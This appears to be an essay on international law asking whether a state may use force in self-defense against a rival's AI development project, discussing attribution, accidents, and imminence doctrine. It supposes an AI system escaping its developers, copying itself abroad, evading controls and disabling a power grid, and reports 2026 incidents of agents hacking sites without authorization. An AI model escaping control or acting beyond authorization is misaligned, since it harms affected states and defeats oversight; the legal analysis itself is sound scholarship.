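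The system's abilities alone are weak evidence that B plans to attack. A system that can find weaknesses in A's power grid can also find and repair them in B's own grid. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical. An outsider could tell them apart only by looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets. A missile silo is better evidence of hostile plans than a data center, but even a silo does not prove that its owner has decided to fire.

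A's 10 percent estimate doesn't support this fear either, because it covers the chance of an accident, not the intentions of B's leaders. If A obtained B's order to attack, A's case would rest on that order, and B's progress in AI would matter only because it gave B the means to carry the order out.

### Lasting superiority and the "act of war" claim

An armed attack is an act by one state against another. A decisive lead in AI would give B more power to harm A later, but B would not yet have harmed A or tried to. Alberico Gentili, an Italian jurist at Oxford, argued in 1598 that a neighbor's growing power can justify war, and Hugo Grotius rejected that justification in 1625. The Charter does not allow war on that ground. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test, in 1949, ended the American nuclear monopoly and transformed the balance of power, but no government called it an armed attack.

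In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja nevertheless claim that pursuing AI dominance "can be considered an act of war". Hendrycks is one of the three strategists behind the theory of mutual sabotage, and Khoja works with him at the Center for AI Safety. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could quickly develop weapons to dominate its rivals, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use. Powerful states would therefore see such a project as an imminent threat to their existence.

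Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and its rivals are trying to preserve a balance of power.

A government might feel attacked for the reasons given in this reply, but none of them amounts to an armed attack. "Act of war" comes from an older body of law, under which states could lawfully go to war and certain hostile acts gave the other side cause to do so. The Charter replaced that system with rules on force and armed attack, and a research project is neither. The project gives B the means to coerce A, but B would not be doing so until it used its lead to demand concessions. If it backed those demands with threats of force, it would break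 Article 2(4).

Hendrycks and Khoja write that states do not yet widely view building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as national security officials understand the stakes. This prediction about future law might come true, but they also say that their form of deterrence does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. Anonymous sabotage cannot create the custom they expect, because no state would be claiming a right to it. Anonymity is also hard to reconcile with the duty to report acts of self-defense. In *Nicaragua*, the Court said that a failure to report may indicate that the state was not convinced it was acting in self-defense.

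Their factual premise is also open to dispute. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A state planning a disarming first strike could never test it under real conditions, and its target could use decoys, move its weapons or keep its systems off any network. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed A could still deter B after losing the race, and B's superiority would threaten A's influence far more than its survival.

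Leaders may strike anyway if they believe otherwise. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that the speed of progress toward AGI matters less for stability than what decision-makers believe about it. A preventive attack is most tempting when they expect a rival to win the race and become far more powerful, perhaps with a monopoly on the technology. He adds that China's leaders might see no point in attacking, because they could let American companies reach AGI and then copy them.

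Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analyze the temptation in more detail, also for RAND. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, the likelihood of an attack depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would stand to lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first state to get it to keep its lead. Burdette and Demelash still consider war unlikely in absolute terms. They find that a preventive attack is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

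That finding makes the "act of war" claim harder to accept as a legal rule. If a bid for dominance were an armed attack, B could use the same argument against A. Once B had its system, it could describe A's project, six months behind, as a bid to overtake it, and B could then strike first. A rule meant to limit force would therefore allow A and B to use force against each other simply because they were competing.

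### Accidents and the International Court

Loss of control is harder to classify because its effects could be the same as those of an attack. Suppose B's system escapes from its developers, copies itself to computers abroad and disables A's power grid. As many people die as in the hostile operation, but B's government is horrified and is trying to stop the system. Lawyers disagree about whether a disaster that B caused unintentionally can be an armed attack.

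The "scale and effects" test from *Nicaragua* favors A. *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) presents it as a test of effects, not intentions, and describes a similar focus on consequences in states' recent positions on cyber operations. On that reading, the deaths in A would count equally whether or not B's leaders intended them.

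Another passage of *Nicaragua* complicates this reading. The Court had to consider whether incursions by Nicaraguan forces into Honduras and Costa Rica were armed attacks. It found the question difficult because it knew very little about the circumstances of the incursions or their "possible motivations". Motivations would be irrelevant if only scale and effects mattered.

The Court came closer to requiring intention in *Oil Platforms* (2003), which Iran brought against the United States. During the Iran-Iraq War, both countries attacked shipping in the Persian Gulf. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, in Kuwaiti waters. In April 1988 an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, struck a mine in international waters. The United States blamed Iran both times, attacked Iranian oil platforms in response and claimed self-defense.

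The Court held that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for either incident. It then asked whether the missile strike, together with a series of earlier incidents, would have been an armed attack on the United States if Iran had been responsible. Iran had allegedly fired the missile from more than 100 kilometers away, so it could not have aimed at that particular ship. There was no evidence that an Iranian vessel caught laying mines was targeting the United States. No one had established that Iran laid the mine that damaged another tanker, the *Bridgeton*, with the "specific intention of harming that ship" or other American vessels. The Court said that these incidents, even taken together, did not seem to amount to an armed attack on the United States.

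If an attacker must intend to harm a particular state, B's accident can never be an armed attack. But in these passages the Court may have been looking only for a link between the weapon and the alleged victim, not laying down a general rule about accidents. Iran was at war with Iraq in waters that ships of many nations used, and the Court had to decide whether the United States was the state under attack. In the same judgment, the Court accepted that mining a single warship might trigger the right of self-defense.

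The American government disliked the passages. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 2004 that a victim need not prove that the attacker specifically intended to harm it before defending itself. Otherwise, he worried, a state that scatters mines in a shipping lane could escape responsibility by not caring whose ships it sank. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court also applied an objective standard to the American claim of self-defense, which bears on mistaken belief.

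### Two arguments against requiring intention

Buchan asks whether a state breaks Article 2(4)'s ban on force when its AI system causes destruction that the state did not intend. Most scholars of the use of force say it does not, because force must be intentional. Buchan distinguishes three versions of this view from his own, which he calls objective responsibility. The table shows when a state would break the ban under each.

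| What the state must intend | Its missile hits the wrong building in the intended country | Its missile hits the wrong country | A malfunction launches a missile that nobody meant to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| To hit that target (specific intent) | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| To use force against that country (hostile intent) | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| To use force against anyone (general intent) | Breach | Breach | No breach |
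| Nothing (objective responsibility) | Breach | Breach | Breach |

B's loss of control resembles the malfunction, so only objective responsibility would make it a breach. The scholars who have studied intention most closely generally favor requiring hostile intent. They point out that the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which preceded the Charter, condemned war as a deliberate policy. They also argue that force is closely related to coercion and threats, and that nobody coerces or threatens another state by accident. Buchan replies that the Charter bans more than war. He argues that the ban on force is a ban on violence, which need not be coercive. A use of force need not require intention just because a threat does.

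State practice is mixed on whether an unintended strike breaks the ban on force. In May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the pilots had an outdated map. China did not expressly accuse the United States of breaking the ban, and many scholars infer from this that an unintended strike does not break it. Buchan points to the Security Council debate, in which China called the bombing a transgression of international law "whether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said that it violated the Charter. He concludes that these governments cared about the result and not the intention, but concedes that none of them named the ban on force.

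A rule that states break the ban when they are careless would explain some of the practice as well as Buchan's rule that fault is irrelevant. The embassy had moved in 1996, and American officials had revised the map twice since then without marking its new location. After the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran accused the United States of doing so on purpose, but added that even a mistaken identification would have involved gross, inexcusable negligence.

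Buchan finds better support in recent statements on cyber operations. None that he reviews requires proof that a state caused the forcible effects intentionally or negligently. Australia and New Zealand refer to "intended or reasonably expected" effects, and the African Union refers to expected effects. Buchan treats expectation as part of causation. The harm must be of a kind that a reasonable state would have foreseen. This differs from negligence, which concerns whether the state took reasonable precautions. If B foresaw a real chance of escape and guarded against it as well as anyone could, it would not be negligent, but on Buchan's account it could still be responsible for the harm.

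He concludes in Part III of the article that state practice is moving toward objective responsibility. He also thinks this is the better rule, because a victim can rarely prove what another government intended, and AI systems are especially likely to do things their operators did not intend. This remains a minority view. Even if it is right, it establishes only that an accident can break the ban on force, not that the victim may respond with force, which requires an armed attack.

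Katie Johnston addresses that further step in the same volume of *International Law Studies*, *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). She argues that the definition of an armed attack contains no subjective element, such as fault or intention. In her view, whether a use of force is grave enough to be an armed attack depends on its scale and effects, regardless of whether it started with a human decision or a machine's output, and whether that decision or output was mistaken. A sufficiently destructive accident could then trigger the right of self-defense, although the *Oil Platforms* passages remain the main obstacle to this view.

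Both authors write about AI systems that states deploy, not projects still in development. In one of Buchan's examples, which comes close to B's case, a state's AI system for defending its own networks malfunctions and attacks computers in another country. B's system might resemble that one if it escaped. Until then, B is running experiments on its own territory, and there are no forcible effects in A to classify.

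### How governments treat accidents

Governments have not treated every deadly accident abroad as an armed attack. In 1986 a state-run Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl and spread radioactive material across Europe, but no country claimed a right to respond with force. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada billed the Soviet Union for the cleanup under a treaty on damage from space objects, and later accepted 3 million Canadian dollars.

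One explanation is that neither object was a weapon, and Buchan takes armed force to require one. It is unclear whether B's research system would count as one. B would compare it to a reactor, since perhaps nobody built it for use as a weapon. A would compare it to a missile that launched itself, because if the system breaks into power grids and shuts them down, it is doing what a cyber weapon does.

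Stray missiles are therefore a closer comparison. In March 2022 India accidentally fired one into Pakistan. Pakistan protested the violation of its airspace and asked for a joint investigation. That November a missile killed two people in a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Polish and NATO leaders concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defense missile and said there was no sign of a deliberate attack. Neither Pakistan nor Poland claimed that it had suffered an armed attack.

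Such cases suggest that governments care about intention, but they don't settle whether an armed attack requires it. The damage was limited and the danger was over within minutes, so force would have served no defensive purpose even if the incidents had qualified as armed attacks. A runaway AI system could go on causing harm for weeks. A's hospitals would need protection just as much as if B had attacked on purpose, and it would be strange to deny A any defense because B meant well. The necessity requirement could prevent abuse, because A has no need to use force if B can stop the system or lets A help stop it.

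This argument helps A only once the system is escaping or has escaped. A wants to act earlier, which is much harder to justify because B does not intend to attack. When an attack is planned, the defender can base a prediction on the attacker's decision. B has decided to let an AI system design its successor, but it has not decided to harm A, so A can offer only an estimate of the risk. If a 10 percent chance of a grave accident were an imminent armed attack, a government could also bomb a badly run reactor or a laboratory studying dangerous viruses in a neighboring country. Few states would accept that, and no case from *Nicaragua* onward supports it.

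### When a private laboratory runs the project

Even if a disaster is as destructive as a war, A can call it an armed attack by B only if it is B's act. This is simple to establish if B's army or a state laboratory runs the project, because under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, even when they exceed their instructions. Magdalena Pacholska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that military AI raises no unique problems under these rules. The AI system has no legal status of its own, so the conduct attributed to B is its officials' decision to build and run the system.

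International law does not normally attribute a private company's conduct to the state. It does so if the state's law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, if the government later adopts the conduct as its own, or if the company acts on the government's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts disagree about how much control is enough, as Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) explains. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control", while the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted the looser standard of "overall control".

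The effective control test is hard to meet. In *Nicaragua*, the United States had financed, trained, equipped and helped to organize the contra rebels, but the Court did not attribute the rebels' violations of the laws of war to the United States, because that required proof that it had directed or enforced the specific operations in which the violations occurred. The Court confirmed this approach in 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, and said that the overall control test stretched state responsibility too far.

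By that standard, B would not be responsible for a private laboratory's conduct merely because B had supplied subsidies, cheap electricity or military contracts. It probably would be responsible if a ministry had ordered the laboratory to let the system design its successor. A state's responsibility can therefore depend on how it organizes its industry. Mueller contrasts American technology companies with China's more centrally controlled AI enterprise. If that contrast is accurate, other states could attribute a Chinese project to its government more easily than an equally dangerous American one.

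Loss of control also makes it harder to attribute the harm to B. Nobody controlled the harmful operation, because neither the laboratory nor the ministry told the system to enter A's power grid. A would have to show instead that B's government controlled the last human decision, which was to start or continue the project. If A can show only that B supervised the laboratory badly, B may have breached its duty of due diligence, but a failure to prevent harm is not in itself an armed attack by B.

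### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

If A cannot attribute the disaster to B's government, it might claim self-defense against someone else on B's territory. Some states hold that a victim state may use force against a non-state group inside another country, without that country's consent, if the group has carried out an armed attack and the host government is unwilling or unable to deal with it. The United States used this argument in 2014 to justify its strikes against the Islamic State group in Syria.

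In *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023), Isabelle Terranova traces earlier uses of the argument, including South Africa's raids into Zambia, Israel's operations in Lebanon, Turkey's in northern Iraq, and the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, though not every government used the phrase. Many states have never endorsed the doctrine, and several have objected that it lets powerful countries use force against weaker ones that have attacked nobody. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the International Court described the right of self-defense as covering an armed attack by one state against another. A year later, in a case between the Congo and Uganda, it left open whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could also trigger the right.

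Terranova expects armed groups to use AI in ways that poor countries cannot stop. She would therefore drop the word "unable", so that a government would keep its protection if it tried to stop an attack and failed. Under her proposal, A could not use force on B's territory just because B's engineers lacked the skill to recapture an escaped system.

The doctrine is of little use to A during the 90 days. B is unwilling to stop the laboratory, but that matters only if there is an attack to suppress, and the laboratory has attacked nobody. After an escape, B might be unable to stop the system, but it would then have strong reason to accept A's help. The doctrine could matter more in a third country whose data centers were hosting copies of the system. If that country refused both to disconnect them and to let A do so, A could invoke the doctrine, though some states would accept its argument and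 others would reject it.

### Whether an AI system could be the attacker

A might even argue that the escaped system is itself the attacker. Article 51 does not specify who must carry out an armed attack. The Security Council reaffirmed the right of self-defense the day after al-Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001, although al-Qaeda was not a legal person. If intention is irrelevant to an armed attack, as Johnston argues, A would only have to show that the system chose targets and caused harm on the scale of a military operation, not that it has a mind.

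The comparison with armed groups is limited because their members are people who can receive demands, surrender or stand trial, and some government may have sent or sheltered them. If purposeful behavior were enough, a self-spreading computer virus might also qualify, but states have treated viruses as tools or crimes of the people behind them. No state is known to have claimed self-defense against an AI system as such. If A did so, it would be proposing new law, even if the disaster it faced made other governments sympathetic.

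Several incidents in 2026 made the question less remote. Tsvetelina van Benthem recounts for EJIL: Talk! that in July OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, a developer of computational tools. Reports in September disclosed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. Another OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorization. OpenAI called that hack "misaligned model activity".

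No government is publicly known to have called any of these incidents an armed attack. This is weak evidence about the law of self-defense, because private companies operated the agents and the agents did nothing comparable to a military strike. Van Benthem describes the incidents as involving relations between companies, or between companies and governments, but not yet between states. The Australian case is the closest to a dispute between states, since the target belonged to a government, but attributing the intrusion to the United States would still require proof of state control.

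Van Benthem then imagines that a state uses an AI model to defend itself and the model interferes with another state's sovereignty without its operators' knowledge. In that case, the victim could immediately attribute the operation to a government. If the operation killed people on a large scale, other states would have to choose between Johnston's view that intention is irrelevant and the more cautious approach in *Oil Platforms*.

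## When an attack counts as imminent

Suppose the disaster A fears would be an armed attack by B. The attack has not happened yet, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers who would let A act earlier usually say that the attack must be imminent. Some mean that it must be about to happen, while others mean that A must be about to lose its last chance to stop it. Their debate usually starts from a dispute over a steamboat that British forces burned in 1837.

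### The *Caroline* affair

In late 1837 Britain was fighting a rebellion in Canada. Rebels and sympathizers, most of them Americans, had occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River, and the *Caroline*, a privately owned American steamer, carried men and weapons to them. On the night of December 29, British and Canadian raiders crossed to Schlosser, New York, where the boat was docked. They killed an American named Amos Durfee, set the boat on fire, and sent it toward Niagara Falls. Green, in *Docking the Caroline* (2006), doubts the often repeated story that a cabin boy died too, because no crew member mentioned him.

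Navy Island has been Canadian since 1783, so the rebels had already invaded British territory when the raiders set out, though Watt (1931), in *The case of Alexander McLeod*, found books that put the island on the American side of the border.

The United States demanded redress. Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, pleaded "the necessity of self-defense and self-preservation". Andrew Stevenson, the American minister in London, replied in May 1838 that British forces had faced no imminent danger. The foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, took more than three years to answer him. Palmerston told the Commons in February 1841 that the need to defend British territory made the capture "perfectly justifiable", according to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates.

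By then the dispute had resumed. In November 1840, New York had arrested Alexander McLeod, a British Canadian, for his alleged part in the raid. Britain demanded his release, arguing that the raid was an official act. Daniel Webster, the new secretary of state, agreed that soldiers are not personally responsible for acts their government orders, but denied that Britain had acted lawfully. A jury later acquitted McLeod.

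Webster's test, set out in a letter to Fox on April 24, 1841, required Britain to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". "Instant" and "overwhelming" describe a danger that is already pressing and too serious to endure. "No choice of means" rules out force if something milder would work, so Webster wanted proof that warning the people on board would have been useless or impossible and that seizing the boat would not have been enough. "No moment for deliberation" means that the raiders could not have waited, even for daylight. Webster added that a state with a good reason to act must still do "nothing unreasonable or excessive", and he objected that the raiders had attacked unarmed, sleeping men without trying to separate the innocent from the guilty.

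Those who use the formula today generally take the clause about deliberation to mean that the defender has no time left to try anything except force. No government could meet the clause if it were read literally, because even a small raid needs a plan. A, which has 90 days and a staff of lawyers, would fail that literal test.

Lord Ashburton, whom Britain had sent to Washington to settle this and other disputes, replied on July 28, 1842. He accepted Webster's principles and argued that the facts satisfied them. He asked how long you must wait for the authorities to help if a man standing on ground you may not enter strikes you with a weapon long enough to reach you. He also said that the raiders had expected to find the *Caroline* at Navy Island, on British territory, and discovered only that night that it was on the American shore. In his view, that discovery left them no time for deliberation.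 He added that they had attacked in the dark to limit the loss of life.

Webster and Ashburton agreed on a rule but never agreed on whether Britain had followed it. Ashburton expressed regret for the violation of American territory, and Webster let the matter drop. That September, The Spectator reported that Webster had accepted the regret "in lieu of an apology" and that neither side had expressly conceded anything.

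Scholars still disagree about whether the raid on the *Caroline* met Webster's requirements. Craig Forcese's chapter *Impasse* describes the British evidence, including testimony from a captured American who had heard the boat's watch tell the company to sleep well because they would be ferrying more men to the island the next day. *The Merits of the Case*, another chapter of the book, quotes a historian who thought that the raid "hardly met" the requirements. Forcese finds little to fault, since the American authorities had been unable to suppress the insurgents, but he acknowledges that the Canadians could have waited until the boat next entered Canadian waters.

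### Whether the formula is law today

In Webster's day, states could still lawfully go to war, so self-defense mattered mainly as a justification for force in peacetime (Nolte and Randelzhofer 2012, *Article 51*). Webster told the US attorney general in March 1841 that the raid might justify reprisals or even general war. The Charter does not allow the victim of such a raid to respond in either way, so his words are now used for a purpose he did not write them for.

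Green gives other reasons for doubt. Webster's test was stricter than the practice of his time, when governments relied on a vague right of self-preservation. Britain bombarded Copenhagen in 1807 because Napoleon might attack from Denmark. In 1817 the United States occupied Amelia Island and invaded Florida, both Spanish territory, and called it self-defense. None of these operations would have met Webster's test. His letters also had little effect on later practice. When Italy bombed and occupied Corfu in 1923 over the murder of an Italian, the body that handled the dispute held that the occupation was lawful.

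Maria Occelli, in *Sinking the Caroline*, concludes that the exchange created no requirement of imminence and that the so-called *Caroline* doctrine is obsolete. In 2001, the ILC classified the incident as a plea of necessity. If the ILC is right, A cannot rely on the incident, because necessity no longer excuses force.

Green thinks that many of these objections are sound but irrelevant. Two governments cannot bind other states by exchanging letters, but those states can adopt the rule later, and its legal status depends on whether they have done so since 1945. He also rejects the objection that Ashburton agreed for political reasons, because all state practice has political motives and custom could not exist if that disqualified it. After reviewing the modern record, he concludes that the formula is not itself customary law, though it is still very useful for understanding that law.

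The ideas in the Caroline formula seem to carry weight, even if its wording does not, because the Nuremberg tribunal relied on it and governments and scholars keep returning to it. The facts of the case do little to help State A, however. Britain was responding to armed men on its own soil and to the boat that supplied them, whereas State B has sent nobody abroad.

### No force before an attack occurs

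On the strictest reading of Article 51, A must wait until the attack occurs. Nolte and Randelzhofer report that, on the prevailing view, the Charter allows self-defense only in response to an armed attack, though they add that most commentators support this view "by no means unambiguously". The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly declared that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it.

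Both the text and the drafters' purpose support this reading. The drafters wanted to reduce unilateral force as far as possible, and a rule that depends on a visible event is harder to abuse than one that depends on a prediction. In a crisis, each side may sincerely expect the other to strike, and a rule that let both act on that expectation would allow the quicker side to start the war.

One objection to this is that a state might not survive the first blow. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), Leys contrasts two leading scholars' views on the point. Yoram Dinstein held that Article 51 excludes preventive force, whatever the Charter's shortcomings. Thomas Franck answered that no one should read a law as requiring states always to await "a first, perhaps decisive, military strike".

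Dinstein's position is less rigid than that contrast suggests, because he allowed what he called interceptive self-defense. In his view, an attack has begun once the attacker commits itself to it in an apparently irreversible way. His example was the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor in December 1941. If the Americans had found and sunk it at sea, they would have been stopping an attack already in motion. The fleet had its orders and its target, and B's project would not resemble it unless B had at least decided to harm A.

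### Force against an attack that is close

Other lawyers accept a right to strike first if the enemy's attack is close in time. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that long-established law lets a threatened state act when an attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. The panel said that a state facing a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. In 2005 Annan endorsed the right to act against an imminent attack, but governments did not include it in their summit declaration that year.

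Nolte and Randelzhofer cautiously take this side. They find it plausible that some attacks can be stopped only before they have done irreversible damage, and in such cases a narrow right to act early serves the purpose of the ban on force. But they think the invasion of Iraq in 2003 confirmed how easily governments can abuse the idea. They would therefore place a heavy burden of proof on the state that strikes, which must present credible evidence to the Security Council and the General Assembly because no competent court is likely to hear the case.

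Supporters most often cite Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had expelled UN peacekeepers, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping and massed troops near the border. Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground, and neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly condemned it. But Israel initially told the Security Council that Egyptian forces had moved against it, so other governments may have been reacting to a claim of ordinary self-defense. The International Court of Justice has not settled the matter either. In *Nicaragua*, it declined to say whether a state may respond to an imminent attack, because neither side had raised the issue.

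Under this reading, A would need to show more than that B's deadline is near, because imminence depends on when an attack will come, not on when B will take a step. If the new system might cause harm within a day of starting, in a year, or never, the approach of day 0 doesn't make an attack imminent.

### The last-window reading

Michael Schmitt, the American law professor who later directed the Tallinn manuals, offered a different test in a 1999 article on computer network attacks. Under his test, a state may use force against a cyber operation that is only preparation for something worse if three conditions are met. The operation must be part of a larger plan that ends in an armed attack. It must be an irrevocable step toward an attack that is near and probably unavoidable. The defender must also be acting in the last window in which it can still counter the attack effectively.

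In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, most of the experts adopted the idea but tied it less closely to time. They said a state may act when the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would lose its chance to defend itself effectively if it waited. That point may come just before the attack or long before it. The argument for this is that a cyberattack can take seconds, so a right to act only when the attack is seconds away would be useless.

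Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the chief legal adviser at Britain's Foreign Office, published 16 principles in 2012 on self-defense against armed groups. He thought that a government deciding whether an attack was imminent should consider all the circumstances, including:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether it would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
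- its likely scale and the harm it would do
- whether the defender will have another chance to act effectively with less harm to others

He added that a state need not know where the attack will take place or exactly what form it will take, provided it has a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an attack is imminent.

In January 2017 Jeremy Wright, Britain's attorney general, adopted these factors as his government's view in a speech in London. Unlike Bethlehem's principles alone, his speech is evidence of *opinio juris*. The United States had published a similar list the month before, and Australia's attorney general endorsed the approach in April. Wright also repeated an earlier British statement that the law does not permit a strike against a more remote threat.

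### Preventive force under another name

Critics answer that the last-window reading permits preventive war, which it claims to forbid. Almost any preventive war has a last moment at which it would be easy and effective. If the closing of that window makes the danger imminent, a government can call a distant threat imminent because it will be harder to deal with next year. The US security strategy of 2002 made an openly broader claim, and many governments rejected it. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, lists "elongated" imminence among the terms that states introduced after September 11 to reshape the law on force, and says that many states have rejected such innovations.

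Oddly, the window depends on the defender's abilities as well as the attacker's plans. If A has hidden a switch in B's data center that will work until the final hour, A must wait. If A can only bomb the building, and B will finish its air defenses in two weeks, A's window closes in two weeks. The less capable A may therefore strike months earlier, even though B has done the same thing in both cases.

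Schmitt and the Tallinn experts hold that a state may not strike first merely because it is about to lose its chance to defend itself. The attacker must also have committed itself to an attack. The experts distinguished a state that is only acquiring the means to attack from one that has decided to use them. Even if a hostile state has devastating cyber weapons, its neighbors have no right to strike until they can reasonably conclude that it has decided to attack.

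A's case depends on the difference between stopping an attack that has been decided on and stopping a capability. The fleet sailing toward Pearl Harbor was carrying out a decision to attack, and the United States might have had only one chance to stop it. A shipyard about to launch an aircraft carrier also presents a last chance, because the carrier will be harder to sink at sea, but nobody has decided to attack anyone with it. B's data center is like the shipyard unless A can show that B intends to attack with the finished system.

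Bethlehem's list preserves this distinction less well, because it includes the probability of an attack but not the attacker's decision, and it gives the factors no weights. A government could argue that a modest probability is enough when the possible harm is enormous, and A would certainly say this about a 10 percent chance of global catastrophe. But Bethlehem was writing about armed groups, many of which had attacked before and said they would do so again. Even for them, he required an objective basis for concluding that an attack was imminent, and an estimate of one in ten is a poor basis when the other side puts the probability at one in a thousand.

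Nolte and Randelzhofer write that the limit on striking early fits the strategies of nuclear powers only while those powers can survive a first strike and retaliate. In their view, the limit would remain in force if that ability disappeared, but states would probably be less willing to respect it. A may be in this position if it believes that B's system will be able to find and disable A's nuclear forces. That fear might explain why A struck B, and other governments might understand it, but it would not make the strike lawful.

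### From day 90 to day 0

The table shows the time left until the day B lets its system design a successor. It assumes that A still knows only what it knew at the start, which was B's plan and its own estimate of 10 percent. As before, it also assumes that the catastrophe, if it came, would be an armed attack by B.

| Days left | No force before an attack occurs | Force if the attack is close | Last-window reading |
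|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Unlawful | Unlawful, because nothing is close | Unlawful, because A has other chances and B has not decided to attack |
| 10 | Unlawful | Unlawful, because B's step is close but an attack may never come | Unlawful without a decision to attack, even if A is about to lose its last chance |
| 0 | Unlawful until the attack begins | Lawful only if strong evidence shows that an attack will follow very soon | Lawful only if an attack is nearly certain and A cannot stop it later |
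| After the system has copied itself beyond reach | Lawful once it attacks, if force would help | Lawful if its attack is close, if force would help | The window for stopping it at the data center has closed |

On these facts the three readings give A much the same answer until day 0, but they differ if A learns more. Suppose that on day 90 A intercepts an order from B's leaders to disable A's power grid as soon as the new system is ready, and that A's only means of stopping the project is an agent in the data center who will lose access on day 80. Under the strict reading A must wait, though Dinstein might accept action once B has irreversibly launched the operation. A lawyer who requires closeness in time would tell A to use the remaining months for diplomacy and an appeal to the Security Council. Schmitt's conditions are harder to apply because he required the attack to be near. Most of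 the Tallinn experts would probably let A act before day 80, because they give less weight to the date of the attack than to whether B has decided to attack and A is about to lose its only defense.

If A learns instead that the system has been evading its engineers' controls, it has better evidence of danger but still no evidence that anyone has decided to attack. Under the last-window reading, A would have to argue that near certainty of an attack can substitute for a commitment to attack. Schmitt's phrase "probably unavoidable" gives that argument some support, since a machine might make an attack unavoidable without any official ordering it. No government has made the argument, and A's 10 percent estimate would not support it.

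In the last row, the danger is greatest, but A can no longer justify the strike it had been planning. Copies of the system are already running on computers in other countries, so bombing B's data center would protect nobody. It would be punishment, which self-defense does not allow. A might have a claim to act against the copies, but that would be a new operation, perhaps on the territory of states that have done nothing wrong.

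### Why AI strains the test

In most of the law's familiar cases, the attacker prepares visibly, for example by moving troops to a border or sending a fleet to sea, so its commitment usually shows before the defender's last chance to act has passed. With an AI project, that chance may pass before the danger is visible. From outside, a training run that will produce an uncontrollable system looks like one that won't. The first clear sign may be the system's escape, and a system can copy itself in far less time than a government needs to plan a strike. If State A waits for evidence that would satisfy the Security Council, it may be too late to prevent the escape.

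A government may argue that by the time it can prove the danger, it will be too late to act. This is a real argument for acting early, but it works equally well when the fear is mistaken, and it describes a danger that no evidence can confirm or rule out. Nolte and Randelzhofer's heavy burden of proof is meant for such claims.

It is also unclear when A's window to act closes. Delaney doubts that the automation of AI research offers a clear red line. Suppose B reaches its goal through nine training runs of ten days each, and A spreads its 10 percent estimate of the risk of catastrophe evenly across them, so that each run carries a risk of about 1.2 percent. A catastrophe is never likely, let alone nearly certain. With 10 days left, if the first eight runs have gone well, only the last 1.2 percent remains, so the case for force has weakened as the deadline approached. If A instead believes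 that all the danger lies in the final run, it should worry when 10 days are left, and a strike with 90 days left is far too early. If it believes that the third run is the point of no return, its last chance comes with 70 days left, two months before anything that B regards as dangerous.

Each version gives a different date for the last window, and choosing between them depends on theories of machine learning that A's own scientists may dispute. Bethlehem could allow a state to act without knowing where a terrorist group would strike because the group clearly intended to attack. A would not know when an attack would come, or whether one would come at all.

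### Letting machines judge a distant threat

Grimal and Pollard propose changing the law so that states need not wait for a threat to become imminent. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022) would let "embodied" AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine such as a robot, authorize force against a grave threat that is not imminent. Their proposal concerns a defender that uses AI to decide when to act. It does not include a right to attack another country's AI project, although A could try to borrow their reasoning.

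Grimal and Pollard argue that waiting can be perverse, because if a state must suffer losses before it responds, its "defense" may amount to retaliation, which the law generally forbids. But force must be a last resort, and a government that strikes in 2021 at a threat expected in 2029 cannot easily show that nothing else would have worked in the eight years between. Grimal and Pollard would have the AI system forecast the whole sequence, including the consequences after the fighting, and apply the test of necessity to the situation it predicts for 2029. If it found that acting sooner would cause less harm, and its plan met their further legal conditions, it could act.

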